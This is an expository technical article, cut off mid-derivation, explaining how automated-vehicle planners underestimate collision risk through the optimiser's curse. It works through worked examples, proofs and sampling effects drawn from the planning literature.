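# The optimiser's curse in collision-risk minimisation: how planners exploit errors in their own risk estimates

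## How a vehicle estimates and minimises collision risk

Many times a second, the part of an automated vehicle's software called the planner chooses among candidate trajectories, each of which is a possible path for the next few seconds together with its timing. Nobody can predict with certainty what other road users will do, so the planner estimates the probability that each candidate would end in a collision and favours those with low estimates. Engineers use the same approach for mobile robots and drones, and satellite operators use a related one to decide when to move a spacecraft out of the way.

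A trajectory's estimated risk is the number the vehicle computes, and its true risk is the actual probability of a collision if the vehicle drives that trajectory. The planner has only the estimates, and when it chooses the trajectory with the lowest one, that estimate tends to be too low. Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse.

Suppose a car must pass a van parked at the kerb, and its planner compares two manoeuvres. Manoeuvre A is a slow pass in the car's own lane, which the sensors observe well throughout. Manoeuvre B swings wide, at higher speed, through a patch of road that the van partly hides from the cameras and the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). The true collision risk is 1% for A and 3% for B. No acceptable vehicle would run risks this large, but round figures keep the arithmetic simple. With perfect estimates, a planner that minimises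 risk always picks A.

Hidden road users are a practical problem. The United States road-safety regulator opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries.

### One planning cycle

In each cycle, perception software first turns data from cameras, lidar and radar into a list of nearby objects, estimating each one's position, heading and speed with some error. A prediction model then forecasts where every road user will go, usually as a probability distribution. For example, it may forecast that a cyclist will probably hold her line but might move out around a van. Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues note in *RAP* (2022) that many teams keep prediction and planning in separate modules because this makes the software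 easier to maintain, debug and interpret. The planner combines the forecasts with the map and the car's own position. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), it then returns a sequence of timed waypoints for the car to follow.

Planners commonly choose a trajectory in two steps, as *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) describes. A generator proposes a set of candidate trajectories, then a scorer scores each one, and the car follows the candidate with the best score. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, calls these two parts the proposer and ranker in *AI Alignment*, an account of its own system. Autoware, an open-source driving stack, calls them the generator and selector in its documentation, *Detailed architectural interface*. Systems that replace the separate modules with one large neural network often keep the selection step. For example, Alpamayo-1.5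 is a 10-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a driving prompt into trajectories. In the experiments in *AlpaSafe* (Wang, Guo and Shi, 2026), it produces eight candidates per decision, one of which must then be selected.

The car follows only the start of each trajectory it chooses before switching to a new one. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues, 2023) describes a mobile-robot planner that computes a new plan every 50 milliseconds, with each plan covering 4 seconds in 20 steps. At that rate, a car would make a hundred separate choices during a five-second pass around the van. Replanning lets the car use new sensor data to correct a bad choice, provided it still has room to do so.

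### The collision probability of a trajectory

A vehicle's footprint is the patch of road that its body covers. The collision probability of a trajectory is the chance that the vehicle's footprint overlaps another road user's at any time within the planning horizon, the stretch of future that the plan covers. Write $E_\tau(t)$ for the car's footprint at time $t$ on trajectory $\tau$, $O(t)$ for the uncertain footprint of the other road user, and $T$ for the length of the horizon. Then

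$$r(\tau) = P\big(E_\tau(t) \cap O(t) \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for some } t \in [0,T]\big).$$

Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, use this definition for racing cars. The phrase "at any time" is the awkward part, because the easy thing to calculate is the probability $p_k$ of an overlap at a single instant $k$. Over a set of instants, the probability of at least one overlap lies somewhere between the largest of these values and their sum:

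$$\max_k p_k \;\le\; r \;\le\; \sum_k p_k.$$

The range can be wide. With $p_k = 1\%$ at each of 20 instants, the trajectory's risk is 1% if the same futures collide at every instant, perhaps because an oncoming car is half a metre further left than expected throughout. If the chance of collision at each instant is independent, the risk is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. The right answer depends on how the errors at successive instants are related, and many planners simply assume a relationship. Mustafa and colleagues take the largest value, while other methods add the values or treat the instants as independent.

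Weiss and Behl measured the error that such shortcuts introduce. For each of 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One simulation, they drew 2,000 possible paths for the other car and checked for overlap at 128 instants over six seconds. They used the share of paths that collided as the reference. An estimate that treated the instants as independent was off by 0.45 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. One that kept only the largest per-instant value and modelled the cars as circles instead of rectangles was off by 0.48. Their own method was off by 0.065. Racing cars pass very close to each other, so the errors in ordinary traffic are probably smaller. The reference also assumes the same distribution of paths as the estimates, so the comparison tests the arithmetic but not the forecast.

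Some researchers also include harm. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as expected severity, so a frontal impact can count for more than a scrape. If every collision counts the same, risk is the collision probability times a constant, and the candidates rank the same as they would by probability alone.

### Three ways to estimate it

Many planners treat the other road user's position as a best guess plus a Gaussian error, the familiar bell curve in two dimensions. If circles stand in for the footprints, they overlap exactly when their centres are closer together than the sum of the two radii. The collision probability at instant $k$ is then the share of the bell curve that falls inside a disc $D$ of that combined radius around the car:

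$$p_k = \iint_D f_k(x,y)\,dx\,dy,$$

where $f_k$ is the probability density of the other road user's position. In Mustafa and colleagues' simulations, robot circles of 32.5 cm and pedestrians of 30 cm give a disc of 62.5 cm. They also allow a weighted mixture of several bell curves, so that a pedestrian may plausibly go either of two ways.

A circle fits a car badly, and whether two rectangles overlap also depends on their headings. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues point out in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025) that much of the literature neglects heading. They cover each vehicle with several overlapping circles, which guarantees an estimate no lower than the collision probability for the real shapes. The guarantee concerns only shape, so if the real errors do not follow the assumed bell curve, or the curve's assumed width is wrong,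 the estimate is wrong however exactly the integral is computed. Beyond a certain point, a wider curve gives a lower collision probability.

Counting avoids the bell curve altogether. The planner draws $N$ futures from the prediction model, checks the candidate against each, and reports the fraction that collide:

$$\hat r(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\,[\text{future } j \text{ collides with } \tau].$$

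In *MMD-OPT*, Sharma and Singh (2024) describe this estimate as simple but useful. It works with any prediction model that can produce samples, including neural networks whose distribution has no known formula. It also covers the whole horizon at once, because a future counts as a collision if it contains an overlap at any point. But with 20 futures the estimate moves in steps of 5 percentage points, which is too coarse to tell manoeuvre A from manoeuvre B, and two runs on identical inputs can disagree. Nishimura and colleagues warn that small samples often underestimate the risk from rare, dangerous events. Using more futures takes longer. Weiss and Behl's 2,000-path reference took 55 milliseconds per scenario on a graphics processor, which is longer than the interval between plans on Mustafa and colleagues' robot. More samples also cannot correct a prediction model that leaves out the cyclist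 behind the van.

A learned scorer is a neural network that maps the scene and a candidate directly to a score, without an explicit forecast. Engineers train it on simulated drives with known outcomes. It is attractive because it is fast: Wang and colleagues' selector processes eight candidates in 0.75 milliseconds, whereas their simulator takes nearly two minutes to run one. Across 525 simulated scenes, 4.9% of the selector's choices led to an at-fault collision or took the car off the road, compared with 6.4% when the car took the model's first candidate. Wang and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because they chose the selection rule after studying outcomes on the same scenes.

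The output of such a network is not necessarily a probability. Only 289 of the 12,600 simulated drives in Wang and colleagues' training data included a collision, so they weight each of those drives about 43 times as heavily as a drive without one. Under that weighting, even a perfectly trained network would give a candidate of average risk, about 2.3%, an output of 50%. The outputs would still rank the candidates in the right order, but they would be too high to read as probabilities.

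Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, note that a competent generator proposes few trajectories on the edge of a collision, so the scorer gets few examples where it has to discriminate. Two trajectories there can be a few centimetres apart and carry opposite labels. Li and colleagues create the missing examples by shifting recorded human drives towards the road edge or the vehicle ahead in graded steps. This raised a 100-point driving score by only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

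### Kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

Aleatory uncertainty is real variability in what will happen. A pedestrian on the pavement beside the van may cross or wait, and in similar situations she would sometimes do one and sometimes the other. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which better data or a better model would reduce. Someone either is or isn't standing in the hidden patch of road right now, and a sensor with a clearer view would show which. Similarly, more data would help to establish how good the prediction model is for people who emerge from behind vans. The estimate for manoeuvre A may reflect mostly aleatory uncertainty, while the estimate for B has a large epistemic part. The planner receives each estimate as a single percentage, which doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty.

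Probability estimates are calibrated over a set of cases if they match the observed frequencies in that set. For example, about 2% of the manoeuvres with an estimated collision risk of 2% should end in a collision. The choice of set matters because an estimator can be right on average across a whole city and still be far too optimistic behind parked vans, if it is too pessimistic somewhere else. Wang and colleagues do not treat their network's outputs as calibrated probabilities and use them only to compare candidates within one scene.

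### Searching for the lowest estimate

A planner choosing between two manoeuvres can score both and take the one with the lower estimated risk. Real streets offer a continuum of paths and speeds, and the simplest way to handle this is to score a long fixed list of candidates. *DriveSuprim* (2025) starts with 8,192 trajectories and filters them down to 256 before the final scoring. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) combines 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles to make 262,144 candidates, then narrows these to 400. Even a list this long may lack the path a particular street requires, because the same list is used for every street.

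Sampling-based search generates candidate trajectories as it runs. In the cross-entropy method, the planner draws a batch of trajectories from a Gaussian distribution, scores them all, keeps the best few, fits a new Gaussian to those, and draws again. After several rounds, the samples cluster in a region of low cost. Sharma and Singh's planner uses a variant of this method with an added step that moves each sampled trajectory towards satisfying lane boundaries and other constraints.

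Gradient descent starts from one trajectory and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the cost fastest. This requires a risk estimate that varies smoothly as the path changes. A count of collisions does not, because shifting the path by a centimetre usually leaves the count unchanged but occasionally makes it jump. If the planner also draws new futures at every step, the same path gets a different score each time, which is why Tolksdorf and colleagues (2025) call for repeatable estimates in planners of this type. Such methods also tend to settle in the nearest local minimum, so a search that starts with a tight pass may never find the wide one.

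These designs compare between eight and 262,144 candidates. A planner that compares more candidates is more likely to find one that looks safe by mistake.

### Risk as a cost and risk as a limit

Planners also have to make progress. Let $J(\tau)$ collect the costs of delay, discomfort and departure from the lane. One option is to add the risk as a further cost and minimise

$$J(\tau) + \lambda\, \hat r(\tau),$$

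where the weight $\lambda$ fixes how much delay the planner accepts for a given reduction in risk. The alternative is a chance constraint, a rule that a plan's estimated collision probability must stay below a set limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\tau J(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat r(\tau) \le \varepsilon.$$

An error in the risk estimate affects a chance constraint and a weighted risk cost differently. Suppose the limit is 2%, and the vehicle correctly estimates manoeuvre A's risk at 1% but estimates manoeuvre B's at 1.5% when it is really 3%. Under the chance constraint, both manoeuvres pass, and the vehicle chooses B because it is faster. If risk is a cost with a heavy enough weight, the vehicle still chooses A despite the error.

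Mustafa and colleagues limit collision risk separately at each instant of the plan, which does not by itself cap the risk of the whole trajectory. They had noticed that chance-constrained planners were often far more cautious than the limit required, so they run three planners in parallel, with limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, and compute the risk of each finished plan. The robot follows the least cautious plan whose computed risk is below 5%, or brakes if there is none.

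The plain collision probability is not the only quantity that can go into these formulas. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst given fraction of outcomes. For a random cost $C$ and a level $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, Nishimura and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\sigma(C) = \inf_{t}\Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{1-\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - t)\big]\Big\},$$

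and the result is the mean of $C$ over the worst $1-\sigma$ of outcomes. Say that manoeuvre B costs nothing in 90% of futures, 10 in the 7% that involve a near miss, and 100 in the 3% that end in a collision. The expected cost is 3.7. At $\sigma = 0.9$ only the worst tenth of futures counts, and CVaR is 37. At $\sigma = 0.95$ it is 64, and as $\sigma$ approaches 1 it reaches the worst case, 100.

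If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, CVaR is the collision probability divided by $1-\sigma$, capped at 1. Below the cap, it ranks the candidates exactly as the collision probability does. CVaR can rank them differently when the cost takes more than two values. Sharma and Singh, for instance, compute it for the amount by which each sampled future violates the clearance requirement.

CVaR also gives some protection against a wrong forecast. Nishimura and colleagues point out that it equals the worst-case expected cost over a set of distributions around the forecast. The set contains every reweighting of the futures that makes none of them more than $1/(1-\sigma)$ times as likely as the forecast does. At $\sigma = 0.9$, a future with a forecast probability of 0.5% can be given a weight of up to 5%, but one with a forecast probability of zero still gets no weight.

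## Why the lowest risk estimate is usually too low

Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the optimiser's curse arises even when each estimate is sound on its own. They studied decision analysis, in which analysts rank options such as investments by estimated value and recommend the highest. The recommended option tends to be worth less than estimated, just as a planner's chosen trajectory tends to be riskier than estimated.

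### The premises

Suppose the planner has $n$ candidate trajectories with true risks $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and estimated risks $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_n$. The argument has three premises.

*The estimates are unbiased.* Any single estimate may be wrong, but if the vehicle could assess the same trajectory many times, with fresh errors each time, its estimates would average to the true risk: $\mathbb{E}[\hat r_i] = r_i$. Smith and Winkler define a true value as the one an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The true risk of a trajectory is likewise a probability, so it can't be determined from one drive that ends safely.

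*The planner takes the smallest estimate*, whichever trajectory it belongs to.

*Errors can change the order.* At least occasionally, some other candidate gets a lower estimate than the safest one.

The chosen trajectory's estimated risk is therefore, on average, below its true risk. An estimate can be low because the trajectory is safe or because an error understates the risk, and choosing the lowest estimate favours both. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the example of a student's best grade from several exams, which probably overstates her ability even if each grade is a fair measure of it.

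Unbiased risk estimates are easy to confuse with calibrated ones. An estimator is unbiased if its estimates average out to the true risk, and calibrated if trajectories given the same estimate have an average true risk equal to that estimate. Suppose that every candidate trajectory has a true risk of 1% and that the estimates scatter evenly around it. The estimates are unbiased but not calibrated, because a trajectory with an estimate of 0.4% still has a true risk of 1%. The planner needs calibrated estimates because it has access only to the estimates, not the true risks, when it chooses a trajectory.

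### The proof

Let $s$ be the truly safest candidate and $c$ the one the planner chooses. The chosen candidate has the lowest estimate of all, so its estimate can't be higher than the safest candidate's: $\hat r_c \le \hat r_s$. This holds every time, so it also holds on average. And since the safest candidate's estimate is unbiased,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat r_i\big] = \mathbb{E}[\hat r_c] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\hat r_s] = r_s = \min_i r_i.$$

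The expected minimum of the estimates is therefore at most the smallest true risk. The other step is shorter. No candidate is safer than the safest one, so $r_s \le r_c$ whatever the planner chooses. Together,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat r_i\big] \;\le\; \min_i r_i \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[r_c].$$

Ben-Haim proves the theorem for values in the same way, with the inequalities reversed. The proof does not require the errors to follow a bell curve, be independent or be equally large, or the list of candidates to be finite. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality (a general result about averages of curved functions) to derive the same bias for a decision rule that minimises an average cost over a data sample. It also relates the bias to overfitting in machine learning.

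The expected minimum and the expected true risk are both averages over many choices, so the lowest estimate may well be too high in any one planning cycle. But when each vehicle in a fleet has a planner that chooses twenty times a second, the average matters more than the error in any one choice.

The two inequalities correspond to two kinds of loss. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate them for companies that test several versions of a product and launch whichever did best. In terms of risk, their identity is

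$$\underbrace{r_c - \hat r_c}_{\text{understatement}} \;=\; \underbrace{(r_s - \hat r_c)}_{\text{estimate below the best true risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{(r_c - r_s)}_{\text{regret}}.$$

The understatement is the gap between the risk the vehicle runs and the risk it computed. Regret is the extra risk it runs because it did not pick the safest candidate. When all the candidates are equally safe, a planner has no regret but can still have a large understatement.

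### When a premise fails

If the car misjudges a cyclist's speed and this shifts the risk estimate for every candidate trajectory by the same amount, the order stays the same and the planner still picks the safest one. Its estimate is wrong this time, but it is right on average if such errors go up as often as down. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each as likely to look better than it is as to look worse. In terms of risk, suppose both trajectories have a true risk of 1% and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.7% or 1.3%. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is 0.7% in three cases out of four, and the lower of the two averages 0.85%. If the errors always agree, the lower estimate averages 1%. If they are always opposite, the planner always picks a trajectory with an estimate of 0.7%.

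In practice, candidate trajectories share part of their error. If the candidates are equally safe and have normally distributed errors of equal size, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the understatement is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be with independent errors. A correlation of 0.75 halves it. Two trajectories a few centimetres apart pass the same cyclist at nearly the same moment, so their errors are almost identical. A list of 262,144 candidates therefore gives far fewer than 262,144 independent chances of an error that makes the risk look too low.

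The curse also disappears if one candidate is so much safer than the rest that no plausible error could make another look safer. The planner then picks it every time, and its estimate is unbiased, as Smith and Winkler point out. Otherwise, the usual error bars are unreliable as well as the estimate. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, warn that conventional confidence intervals are unreliable for a policy or investment strategy that researchers selected because it performed best.

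Any bias already in the risk estimates adds to the selection effect or offsets it. Deliberately oversized vehicle shapes raise the estimates, and a large enough upward bias cancels the curse. Optimism from another source can be mistaken for the curse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the return that several planners predicted for their plans with the return they received. Every planner was too optimistic, by 2.05 to 2.19 points in the main comparison. The paper attributes this to how the value estimate was trained, which favours high values, and finds no evidence that its gradient-based planner exploited model errors more than a sampling planner did. But all of these planners search for the best plan, so the comparison cannot rule out a selection effect of similar size in each.

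The proof assumes unbiased risk estimates, which a road vehicle is unlikely to have. Prediction models make systematic errors in particular situations, and a search can find those as well as random errors. The proof shows that the lowest estimate would still be too low even without these biases.

### How large the effect is when errors are equal

Smith and Winkler calculate the expected disappointment when all options have the same true value and their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. With three options, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. Ben-Haim reproduces their figures of 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. With 30 options, it is about two standard deviations, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook, as quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

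For a planner, suppose that every candidate has a true risk of 1% and that the estimates have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. With three candidates, the lowest estimate averages

$$1\% - 0.85 \times 0.3\% \approx 0.75\%.$$

With 30 candidates, the multiplier is 2.04 and the average lowest estimate falls to 0.39%. The 27 extra candidates lower the computed risk by more than a third of a percentage point, but the vehicle's real risk is 1% in both cases.

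*Search or Scoring?* (2026) describes the same pattern in planners that choose actions by predicting what the camera would see. It models the predicted cost as the real cost plus a random error with mean zero. When the errors are large and there are many candidates, the one with the lowest predicted cost is usually the one whose cost is most underestimated, and a larger search mainly lowers the predicted cost rather than the real one. The analysis assumes the candidates are fixed in advance. In the cross-entropy method they depend on earlier scores, so the paper presents its results there as predictions to test, not guarantees. If a planner scores every round with the same flawed estimator, an error that makes a candidate look good in an early round draws later samples towards that candidate.

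The underestimate grows with the number of candidates, quickly at first and then slowly. The sampling planners in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compare between 50 and 200 candidates at a time. For independent, bell-shaped errors, the multiplier is 2.25 at 50 candidates and 2.75 at 200, so quadrupling the number of candidates adds only half a standard deviation. In the example above, the lowest estimate would average 0.33% with 50 candidates and 0.18% with 200. At about this point the bell curve describes the errors poorly, because it allows negative probabilities.

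Smith and Winkler note that equal true risks are in a sense the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not separate the candidates. They also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. A simulation error made the 2006 paper's figures for expected disappointment in that case wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, gives new ones. The corrected effect is larger and fades more slowly as the options move apart. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures. The table gives the corrected ones, with a column that converts them for a planner whose estimates have a standard error of 0.3 points.

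| Gap between neighbouring true values (standard deviations) | Expected disappointment (standard deviations) | Chance of choosing the best option | Average understatement of risk at an error of 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0.25 points |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.16 points |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.06 points |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.02 points |

If the true risks of the three trajectories are one standard deviation apart, for example 1.0%, 1.3% and 1.6%, the planner picks the safest one nearly three times in four. But on average it still understates the risk of its chosen trajectory by more than half as much as when all three risks were equal.

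As a search discards the obviously dangerous trajectories, the remaining ones tend to become more alike in true risk, which makes the underestimation worse. They also become more alike in shape and so share more of their errors, which reduces it. The net effect depends on the estimator. For example, if it draws new random futures for every candidate, even neighbouring trajectories have separate errors.

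### When errors are unequal

In the examples so far, every candidate's estimate was equally reliable. At the parked van, the estimate for manoeuvre B is less reliable than the one for manoeuvre A, because the car can see all of A's path but only part of B's. In this example, the true risks are closer than before, at 1.0% for A and 1.2% for B, and the standard errors are 0.1 percentage points for A and 0.6 for B.

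B wins if its error is low enough to make up the difference of 0.2 points. For independent, bell-shaped errors, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.61$ points, so

$$P(\hat r_B < \hat r_A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.0 - 1.2}{0.61}\right) \approx 0.37,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The planner picks the more dangerous manoeuvre about 37% of the time. When it does, B's estimate averages about 0.6%, half its true risk. When A wins, its estimate averages 0.99%, almost exactly right. So the estimate is worst on the occasions when the choice is wrong.

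Averaged over all the choices, the lowest estimate is 0.84% and the vehicle's true risk is 1.07%, so the estimate is 0.23 percentage points too low. In Berman and colleagues' terms, 0.16 points of this is the gap between the estimate and the lowest true risk available, and the other 0.07 points is regret, the gap between that lowest risk and the vehicle's true risk.

If B's standard error were also 0.1 points, the planner would pick B only 8% of the time. If both were 0.6 points, it would pick B 41% of the time, slightly more often than in the unequal case. Equal errors can therefore cause wrong choices too. But when all the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the candidates, the planner can't do better with the same information than to pick the lowest estimate, and only the reported risk needs correcting. When reliability varies, a low estimate from a poor view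 is weaker evidence of safety than an equally low one from a clear view, and a planner that ranks them equally makes avoidable mistakes. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with a prior expectation and gives less weight to noisier estimates, so it can change the ranking.

Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, says the curse is over-optimism about the value of a choice, not bad decisions. This describes the equal case fairly. It is less reassuring in the van example, where the planner also steers the car into the hidden patch of road because it underestimates the risk there.

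A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labelled 50, with no error. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their estimates have large random errors and range from 36 to 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest estimate therefore gets 45 coins, five fewer than the box labelled 50 holds.

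A planner is more likely to be misled when it compares many poorly known candidates. With two candidates of equal true risk and symmetric errors, the noisier one has the lower estimate half the time, so noise gives it no advantage. But suppose the planner compares A with ten versions of B, each with a true risk of 1.2% and an independent error of 0.6 points. At least one of the ten then has a lower estimate than A about 99% of the time, and the lowest estimate averages roughly 0.3%. A planner that searches widely through a part of the road it can't see well will almost always find a manoeuvre there that looks safer than the one it can see. If the versions of B differed only slightly, they would share most of their errors, and an estimate below A's would be less likely.

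### Why a limit on risk does not avoid the problem

Under a chance constraint the planner doesn't look for the lowest estimate, but it still selects on the estimate, because only plans that appear to meet the limit $\varepsilon$ can pass. For a plan of true risk $r$ with an unbiased estimate,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r \,\big|\, \hat r \le \varepsilon\big] \;\le\; r,$$

because the test removes the highest estimates and keeps the rest. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, describes the general version: people systematically overvalue an uncertain option when they accept it because its estimate passes a threshold. It needs no competition between options and can occur with a single plan.

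Plans whose risk was underestimated are therefore overrepresented among those that pass. A plan whose true risk is above the limit passes only if its estimate is too low, while some safe plans fail because their estimates are too high. Suppose the limit is 1% and the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. A slow manoeuvre has a true risk of 0.4%, and ten faster ones each have a true risk of 1.2%, so all ten should fail. Each fast manoeuvre has a 25% chance of an estimate below 1%. If their errors are independent, at least one passes in about 95% of planning cycles, and the planner chooses it because it is faster. Its estimated risk averages 0.82%, against a true risk of 1.2%. The vehicle almost always exceeds the limit, although every estimate is unbiased and every plan it drives has passed the test.

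Not every constrained planner has this problem. When the slow pass meets the limit, its estimate is on average less than 0.02 points too low, because its estimates are usually so far below the limit that the test rejects almost none of them. The problem arises with plans whose true risk is near or above the limit, and a planner designed to save time favours those plans whenever faster driving carries more risk. Mustafa and colleagues' robot follows a rule of this kind, preferring the least cautious plan that passes.

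The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives a related warning that when a planner works inside a learned model, meeting a cost limit in the model does not prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) replaces a chance constraint with a count over random samples, and sets the permitted share of violations in the sample separately from the true limit. According to *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (2022), a plan that passes the sampled test will meet the true limit with high probability if the permitted share is stricter than that limit and the sample is large enough.

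A stricter limit also rejects safe plans more often. If the vehicle above tests its plans against a limit of 0.6% instead of 1%, at least one of the fast plans passes in only about 21% of cycles, but the safe, slow plan fails in a quarter of cycles. If no plan passes, the vehicle may have to brake unnecessarily.

Engineers will notice overestimates of risk more easily than underestimates. Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated eight overtaking manoeuvres with identical uncertainty, using sampled collision probabilities. In four of them, the planner reached a point where it could find no plan that met its constraints, a failure that is immediately visible. When a plan passes because of an underestimate, nothing in the vehicle's behaviour reveals the error. The drive usually ends without a collision, since even a risk several times the limit is small on any single drive.

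### The winner's curse and specification gaming

The optimiser's curse takes its name from the winner's curse, which Thaler (1988) traces to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who described it in 1971. Several companies bid for drilling rights that are worth the same to all of them, and each has its own unbiased estimate of that value. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated the value and may pay too much. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* reports an experiment in which the number of bidders and their uncertainty about the value both affected how often the winner's curse occurred and how severe it was. The number of bidders corresponds to the number of candidates in a planner, and their uncertainty corresponds to the size of the errors in its risk estimates.

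In an auction, many people estimate the value of one object, whereas a planner estimates the risk of many trajectories itself. The planner can therefore inspect every estimate before it chooses, but a bidder usually can't see the rival estimates and has to compensate by lowering its bid by an amount that depends on how the others bid. The auction most like risk minimisation is one for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, where the winning firm has very likely underestimated its costs, an example that a reader raises under Gelman's post.

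Specification gaming is a different fault, in which a system does well by the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend, because the objective is wrong or incomplete. If the objective counts only collisions, a planner with perfect estimates might pass a cyclist with five centimetres to spare, or wait behind the parked van indefinitely. In each case the true collision risk could be as low as the planner computed. *Towards Safe World Models* likewise notes that planning can fail even when the model predicts the physical consequences accurately.

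Engineers can use a simulator in which they know the true risk to tell whether dangerous choices come from errors in the planner's risk estimates or from its objective. If the dangerous choices stop when the engineers replace the estimates with the true risks, the estimates were the cause. If the car still passes too close to a cyclist, the engineers have to change the objective, for instance by adding a penalty for passing too close. The planner must then estimate that penalty too, and when it searches for trajectories with a low penalty, it will favour those whose penalty it has underestimated.

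## Too few sampled futures make a risky trajectory look safe

A planner that counts collisions over a sample of futures can underestimate risk even if its prediction model gives every possible future its correct probability. With such a model, the fraction of sampled futures that end in a collision is an unbiased estimate of the true risk for a trajectory fixed in advance. But when the risk is small, the most likely estimate is often zero.

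### How often a risky trajectory scores zero

If a trajectory has true risk $p$, it avoids a collision in any one future with probability $1-p$. For $N$ independent futures,

$$P(\text{no collision in } N \text{ futures}) = (1-p)^N.$$

If a trajectory's true collision risk is 1% and the planner samples 100 futures, the probability that none of them contains a collision is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The planner therefore estimates zero risk more than a third of the time. The rest of the time it estimates 1% or more, and over many repetitions the estimates average 1%.

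Now suppose the planner compares 20 candidate trajectories, each with a true risk of 1% and its own 100 sampled futures. On average, about seven candidates have an estimated risk of zero, and the chance that at least one does is $1 - (1-0.37)^{20}$, or about 99.99%. The planner therefore almost always chooses a trajectory with an estimated risk of zero and a true risk of 1%.

More samples help, but the number needed grows as the risk shrinks. For a trajectory with collision risk $p$, the planner needs about $3/p$ futures to reduce the chance of a zero score to 5%, which is 300 futures at a risk of 1%. For 20 candidates at that risk, it needs about 600 futures each to reduce the chance that any of them scores zero to 5%. At a more realistic risk of one in 100,000, a single trajectory needs about 300,000 futures, 150 times as many as Weiss and Behl used for their reference values.

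Zero scores also produce ties, which the planner has to break using something other than risk. At the parked van, manoeuvre A has a true risk of 1% and manoeuvre B 3%. With 20 futures each, A scores zero 82% of the time and B 54% of the time. B's collision count is no higher than A's in about 61% of planning cycles. If the planner breaks ties in favour of the faster manoeuvre, and that is B, it picks B in all of those cycles.

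### When every candidate faces the same futures

Many planners draw one set of futures and check every candidate against it. This saves time and makes the comparison fairer, because an unusual draw affects all the candidates. Suppose B collides in every future in which A does, and in some others. With a shared set, B's estimated risk can never be lower than A's. The two still tie whenever the set contains none of the 2% of futures in which only B collides. With 20 futures that happens 67% of the time, so a planner that breaks ties by speed picks B slightly more often than it did with separate samples.

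For the 20 candidates with a 1% risk, the effect of sharing sampled futures depends on how often they collide in the same ones. If they all collide in the same futures, either all of them score zero or none do, and the chance that at least one scores zero falls from near certainty to 37%. If each collides in a different 1% of futures, that chance is at least as high as it was without sharing.

A planner can also fit its path to the particular futures it sampled. Suppose a pedestrian will step into the lane at some moment in the next ten seconds, with every moment equally likely, and the car will hit her if it arrives within half a second of that moment. Every arrival time between 0.5 and 9.5 seconds then has a true risk of 10%. With 30 sampled futures, an arrival time fixed in advance has an estimated risk of zero only 4% of the time. But a planner that can choose any arrival time in that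 range needs only a one-second gap somewhere among the sampled moments, which exists 83% of the time. If it picks an arrival time in the middle of that gap, it estimates the risk as zero when the true risk is still 10%.

In stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with uncertain outcomes, researchers call this approach sample average approximation: they replace an expected cost with its average over a sample and minimise the average. Its optimistic bias is a standard result. If $F(\tau,\omega)$ is the cost of trajectory $\tau$ in future $\omega$, then

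$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\tau \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F(\tau,\omega_j)\Big] \;\le\; \min_\tau \mathbb{E}\big[F(\tau,\omega)\big],$$

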